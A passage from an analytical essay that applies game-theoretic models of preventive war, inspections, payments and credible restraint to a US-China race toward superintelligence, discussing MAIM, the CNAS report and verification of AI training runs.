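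MIRI also finds the argument circular. In the original proposal, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs something like inspections before it can tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can start with the spying they already do and add better checks later. This resolves the circularity only if the spying is good enough to make the first threats credible.

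Their disagreement about whether sabotage does enough damage to deter a state closely resembles the mathematics of the earlier games. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state told to stop its program or lose it will lose it either way, so it might as well continue. The suspected state in Debs and Monteiro's model is similarly hard to deter because, if caught, it loses only k, the program's cost.

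For AI, k may be close to zero. The chips already exist and customers help pay for them, so handing more of the research to AI costs little extra. With E = 0.8 and k = 0.01, the watching state could deter a rival only by catching almost 99 percent of attempts. If it could also impose an extra loss of 0.2 on a rival it caught, catching 79 percent would be enough.

MIRI reaches the same conclusion through a verbal argument. It argues that threats only to delay a program are too weak for stakes this high, so MAIM would have to rely on threats against other things the rival values. Those threats are less believable because they are more dangerous to carry out. MIRI does allow that a cautious government might give up a risky project if it expected to lose a huge investment or start a war.

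Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If other states tie their threats to the riskiest methods, that state has reason to choose safer ones. This is a good answer to Rehman and colleagues, because a state that gives up only the riskiest research keeps the rest of its AI industry and so has something to lose by cheating.

They go further and argue that a state which protects its project against sabotage and refuses all transparency would confirm its hostile intentions. Jelnov and colleagues' model gives a reason to doubt this inference, because innocent states in the model often refuse inspection. An AI company has an innocent reason to guard its data centers, since criminals and foreign spies want to steal its models.

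MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can see more easily. But very few large data centers are about to produce a superintelligence, so by the threshold calculation a threat to attack every one of them is hard to believe. The idea makes more sense as part of a treaty, where a violation would be evidence of bad intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had proposed something similar in 2023, when he called for an international ban on advanced AI development that states would enforce with airstrikes if necessary.

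### The CNAS report

Stokes's report for CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and considers what the American and Chinese governments would do. It does not forecast when AGI will arrive. It recommends that officials rehearse such a crisis to work out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI program. News reports in September 2026 presented Stokes as calling for the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centers, but CNAS's summary of the report is more cautious.

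Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough that puts China close to AGI before the United States. Washington would then have to consider diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centers that train and run the system, possibly before the AGI was complete. Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that Stokes regards strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He is less worried about cyberattacks, which he suggests might not provoke large-scale retaliation (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). In the models' terms, he puts C high for bombing and low for sabotage.

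At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This is sensible whether or not one supports strikes, because a government that sets its standard of proof during a crisis will probably set it too low. His report also recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

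The report divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive strike belongs to the second phase. But Stokes accepts that AGI might emerge gradually or without anyone outside noticing, in which case the phases would blur together. The government would have to recognize the second phase to act on it, and that phase may be the hardest to recognize.

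Other parts of the report weaken the case for a strike. If AGI does not bring dominance automatically, the United States would still have time to respond after China had it, and Stokes recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology. A state that can copy its rival's success within a year loses much less from it, so E is smaller and the threshold for an attack is higher.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that attacking data centers for what China might do with them later would be the height of recklessness. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, similarly accused the report of treating a technology that does not exist yet as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. These criticisms are strong as long as AGI looks remote, but they don't address the case Stokes assumes, in which it is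 about to arrive. The Chinese reaction does show a drawback of planning in public, since Beijing can interpret what Washington intends as a study as preparation for an attack.

### Why leaders might hold back, and when they might not

MIRI's essay ends with the question of why states seem to do nothing more than restrict exports if they have such strong reasons to sabotage one another's AI programs. Perhaps they already do more in secret. Rendall and colleagues offer three other explanations.

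One reason a leader might not attack a rival's AI program is disbelief. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders who have never dealt with anything like it may dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who thinks E is small has no reason to attack, however fast the rival advances. Another reason is that an attack might fail, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a program. The last is that the rival has nuclear weapons.

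Hendrycks and Khoja give less weight to disbelief. They argue that spies and military hackers routinely prepare against a rival's technology, and that analysts in both countries understand the stakes. The means of attack will therefore probably be ready, but a president would not necessarily order an attack. Kennedy's and Johnson's governments reached different conclusions about China's bomb even though nobody doubted that nuclear weapons were real.

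Disbelief in superintelligence is also an unreliable protection against preventive war. The watching state's leaders might change their minds within weeks if they saw an AI do something they had thought impossible, and this would happen just when the rival was furthest ahead. The rival might not share their new view, whereas in the models both states know E, so the suspected state understands why it is in danger. A government that regards superintelligence as a fantasy would not expect anyone to fight over it, so it would ignore threats that might otherwise have restrained it.

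Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a state could plainly see that its rival's AI was improving itself at great speed. They suggest that a state might risk nuclear war to avoid domination by a rival, just as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. If they are right, better intelligence can lead to war, as it does in Bas and Coe's game when a state gets proof that its rival's program has reached the advanced stage. In Debs and Monteiro's game, better intelligence has a calming effect, because a state never starts a program that its rival can see.

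They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims. The United States and China already risk a war there for other reasons. A state that would never bomb a data center might still be less willing to back down in a crisis over the island if it thought the outcome would decide the AI race.

### When both sides are racing

Most of the earlier models have one state that watches and another that is suspected, but the United States and China each watch and suspect the other. A state that sabotages its rival while continuing its own program gives the rival a reason to do the same, and each may decide to act early because it expects the other to. This could already happen in Bas and Coe's 2012 model, in which power could shift either way and fear of a later war was enough to start one.

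Hendrycks and Khoja reject the view that threats of sabotage are coercive, a view they attribute to Rehman and colleagues. They regard the pursuit of dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defense. In Levy's terms, sabotage would still be prevention, since no attack would be under way. And if both states are pursuing the same technology, each can claim self-defense against the other with equal justification.

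A frightened state can also race its rival instead of attacking. If it believes it can catch up, it loses less by waiting. The United States similarly answered the Soviet bomb with a military buildup instead of going to war. The option to race probably makes an attack less likely while the race is close. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing brings a different danger, because states in a hurry take less care over safety, and both could lose control of the AI they build.

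A state with no hope of catching up is in a worse position. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry. They think it might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' programs or stealing their best models. Russia also has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, the part of its power it would most fear superintelligence making useless.

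## What could reassure the watching state

The watching state attacks when it thinks the probability that its rival is arming exceeds the strike threshold, C/E. Inspections can prevent an attack by showing that there is no program, and payments can do so by giving the suspected state less reason to start one. A promise not to abuse new power reduces E if the watching state believes it. All these remedies depend on a state keeping a promise it may later want to break.

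### Inspections that reveal too much

States spend about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces, and many could save money by agreeing to arm less. They rarely do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) finds this explanation incomplete, because a state can let inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch cheating at once, but they would also learn other things, such as how weak the state's forces are and how its leaders protect themselves.

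In Coe and Vaynman's model, the suspected state chooses each year whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms. Openness makes an investment easier to detect, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a war. A deal can therefore work only if the watching state catches cheating often enough to deter it, without learning so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

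Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, and each year's prize is worth 0.9 of the previous year's, so all the years together are worth 10. A war now would leave the watching state with 6 and the suspected state with 2. A program costs 0.05 a year, has a 30 percent chance of success each year, and would give the suspected state 7 if it succeeded. Without a deal, the watching state attacks. A deal saves the 2 that war would destroy, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. Under Coe and Vaynman's conditions, the reward prevents cheating only if the watching state catches at least 60 percent of attempts each year, so it needs inspectors if its spies catch 30 percent.

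Now suppose that every ten percentage points of extra detection also add 0.1 to what the watching state would get from a war, at the suspected state's expense. A deal then works if inspections catch between 69 and 86 percent of attempts. The minimum is higher than 60 percent because a state with better prospects in war offers a smaller reward. If every ten points add 0.2, no deal works, because inspections would have to catch at least 83 percent of attempts, but above 58 percent a war becomes so attractive to the watching state that no division satisfies both sides.

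Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This qualifies Debs and Monteiro's result, because hidden arming leads to war only if the suspected state cannot safely reveal what it is doing.

The tension between proof and safety depends on the weapon and on what else is at the site. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily count the large ships in open shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft and armies because doing so would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few war supplies it had.

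The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1987, when they banned land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty relied on more limited inspections, including the use of a sensor at a missile plant that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

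Coe and Vaynman also apply their theory to Iraq, where the same office hid the weapons programs and protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who investigated that office could learn how to attack him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman reject the common view that he stayed ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran, and cite research that found no evidence for it. They are persuasive that he feared inspectors, but he could also have wanted to deter Iran. Their claim that fully open inspections would have prevented the war is less convincing, because the United States invaded less than two weeks after inspectors reported finding no nuclear program.

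A deal can succeed without complete openness if it gives enough warning. The 2015 agreement with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), the agreement's main aim was to give other states at least a year's notice if Iran rushed to build a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that access to the bases might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept, because it would have shown the United States what to bomb.

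### Paying a state not to build

A watching state can sometimes pay its rival every year not to arm, as the repeated version of Debs and Monteiro's game shows. *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), by Bas and Coe, finds that states can make such a deal only if they would otherwise end up in a costly conflict, presumably because avoiding a less costly one would save too little. Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when the watching state thinks it is close to success, and less likely in between.

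Cheating on a deal may be hardest to deter when the program is partly developed. Early on, the watching state can punish cheating only with sanctions, but a state with a rudimentary program is far from gaining anything by cheating. A state close to success has much more to gain, but its rival can credibly threaten to attack at once. A program in between may be valuable enough to tempt its owner to cheat but not yet dangerous enough to make that threat believable.

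Late deals have to be more generous, and if the suspected state expects a better offer later, it will refuse a modest one now and keep building. Bas and Coe report that the history of nuclear deals supports these predictions.

Lawrence writes that the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea averted American military action but did not ultimately keep North Korea from getting the bomb. The agreement froze the country's plutonium program for eight years, according to CNAS (2019). North Korea violated the spirit of the deal by secretly starting to enrich uranium, but only after the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised.

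The suspected state also has to trust the watching state. Libya gave up its weapons programs in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its government. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. On June 17, 2026, the two countries signed a memorandum to end their war, but they still had to agree on a "final deal," which the text committed them to negotiate within 60 days, according to Herrera Almela of the think tank BASIC.

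Spaniel (2019) argues that deals can still last, because a watching state that stops providing the agreed benefits gives its rival a reason to build. This threat protects the suspected state only if it can still restart its program. Libya had handed over the equipment it would have needed to do so. A deal that leaves the equipment in place protects the suspected state better but gives the watching state less warning.

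It may also help if the rival can deny that it cheated. A government that admits to cheating can look weak at home if it gives in. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that civilian uses of nuclear technology make it easier for a state to back down, because it can say that it never had a weapons program.

### Why a weak state may prefer doubt

Some states may refuse both inspectors and payments because they benefit from uncertainty. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a strong state that does not know whether a weak one has advanced weapons. The strong state may be a dove, which never wants to attack an unarmed rival; a hawk, which attacks even an armed one; or an opportunist, which attacks only if it thinks its rival is probably unarmed.

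Suppose 40 percent of strong states are doves, 40 percent are opportunists and 20 percent are hawks. If inspectors always reveal the truth, a weak state faces a 60 percent chance of attack without weapons and a 20 percent chance with them, so it has a strong reason to arm. If it refuses inspectors, the chance of attack is the same whether or not it has armed. Weapons would then help only if an attack came, so it may decide not to pay for them.

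Doubt can therefore benefit the strong state too, by making the weak state less likely to arm. But it also leads some opportunists to mistakenly attack a state that has weapons. In another version of the game, the strong state can demand inspections before the weak state decides whether to arm. Only opportunists make this demand, because doves and hawks don't need the information. The weak state responds by trying to arm, and lets inspectors in only if it succeeds.

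Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, found that doubt about a rival's program has fewer advantages when the strong state can offer money as well as attack. In most of the situations they consider, inspections are more likely than doubt to bring peace. The strong state is also more willing to pay when it can check that its rival has stopped.

Doubt about a weak state's strength deters an enemy like Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist, which attacks because it thinks its rival is weak. But the same doubt provokes a watching state, which attacks because it thinks its rival is becoming strong.

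### A promise not to abuse a lead

Inspections and payments are meant to stop a program. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) instead asks how the United States could keep developing AI and still convince its rivals that it would never threaten their survival. In the earlier models' terms, the United States is the suspected state and its rival is the watching state. The paper models the problem as a game with four steps.

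1. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which.
2. It chooses a signal of restraint that costs it m.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side c.
4. If there is no attack, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V_D to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. It costs the rival V_B, which is more than c.

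What matters most is when the leading state has to pay the cost.

| Signal | When the leading state pays | Example | Can it prevent an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow its rules | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | No |
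| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

Sunk and installment costs fail to reassure the watching state because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. It will accept any cost a restrained state would accept, then exploit its advantage later. By contrast, a large enough penalty for breaking a promise of restraint gives even an aggressive state a reason to keep that promise, although the promise doesn't reveal which kind of state is making it, because both kinds make it.

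In a variation of the game, the promise does reveal the state's type. An aggressive state would rather fight at once than make the promise if leaving its advantage unused would be worse than a war and the penalty for breaking its word is at least V_D + c.

The penalty for breaking a promise is hard to make large enough. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a state that dominated the world would have little reason to care about its reputation abroad. Sums that look enormous today might also look small to a country that AI had made far richer.

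Leaders can change too. Let p be the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival refrains from attacking only if p is at most c/V_B. This is the same as the strike threshold, except that c counts only the rival's own losses. With the costs used earlier for AI, the rival would attack openly only if p exceeded 75 percent, but would resort to sabotage if p exceeded 12.5 percent.

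Patell and Guest present this formula as a problem for promises backed by a large penalty, but it applies only partly to such promises. A penalty of at least V_D would also restrain a state that had just turned aggressive, unless its new leaders valued domination more than avoiding the penalty. The formula fits best when the penalty is too small to restrain the leading state and the rival has to rely on its estimate of that state's intentions.

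Even a modest improvement in that estimate could prevent an attack. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then abuse it. The overall danger is 15 percent, enough to justify the sabotage in the example. If diplomacy and new laws lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse to 40 percent, the danger would fall to 10 percent and the rival would hold back.

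Patell and Guest think the United States could soon start on several measures to reassure rivals. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems learn to follow, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over secret weapons programs, covert action and decisions to use force. They expect each measure to be weak alone but think several together might be enough. Some could backfire. For example, special rules for AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were close.

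Patell and Guest's stronger proposals are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize them if it broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. Many of these would need new technology, and they think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

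### Containment as a test of intentions

In Patell and Guest's game, the rival can only attack or wait. A watching state with more options may learn more from its rival's behavior. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that can also contain a rising one without going to war. If the declining state trusts its rival, a hostile rival has an incentive to act friendly until it is strong. Limited containment reduces the reward for this deception, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. Yoder finds that this evidence can be good enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large.

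The method causes some needless rivalry between states whose goals are compatible. It also works only if containment removes enough of the reward for deception, which is doubtful if AI offers complete dominance. The watching state learns nothing from containment unless it leaves the rival a real choice, and American limits on chip exports may leave China too little choice.

### Proving that no hidden AI program exists

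A promise of restraint does not reduce the danger that a rival might lose control of its AI. States would have to limit AI development itself to do that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence if they feared losing control of it enough. If they feared this somewhat less, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same, and that trust would probably require some way to check that the other had paused.

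*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this problem to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

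For AI, Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Laboratories and data centers would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint body would compare them with lists of chips and request access if something looked wrong. Some chips might also be able to prove how much work they had done without revealing the training method, much as the 1987 missile sensor kept designs secret. The agreement would provide warning but would not limit what either state could build.

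Daley expects the difficulties to make one another worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets, while restricting access leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better analysis of the records would help inspectors catch cheating, but it would also help them infer things they were not supposed to learn. A state that expected a lasting monopoly on powerful AI would have little reason to take part.

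An agreement based on computation would also miss leading models that need as little of it as some of Anthropic's did in 2026.

Patell and Guest point out that a state would have to prove both that the AI systems its rivals know about cannot or will not help it dominate them, and that it has no powerful systems they don't know about. Proving the second might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Even the first would be hard to establish for long, because anyone with access to a model's files can cheaply retrain it to do what it previously refused.

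Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the tension will be severe for AI. AI has many civilian uses, and inspectors in a data center could, like spies, learn methods that would speed up their own country's program.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far made much more modest arrangements. In September 2026, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

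Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

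Human control over weapons would not show either country how close its rival was to a decisive advantage. The incident channel could be more useful, because it would let a government ask about an alarming sign before acting. In Jelnov and colleagues' game, a watching state with good intelligence gains most from reducing false alarms. But an innocent state and a guilty one would both give a reassuring answer, so the channel would prevent a mistaken strike only if the caller could check the answer.
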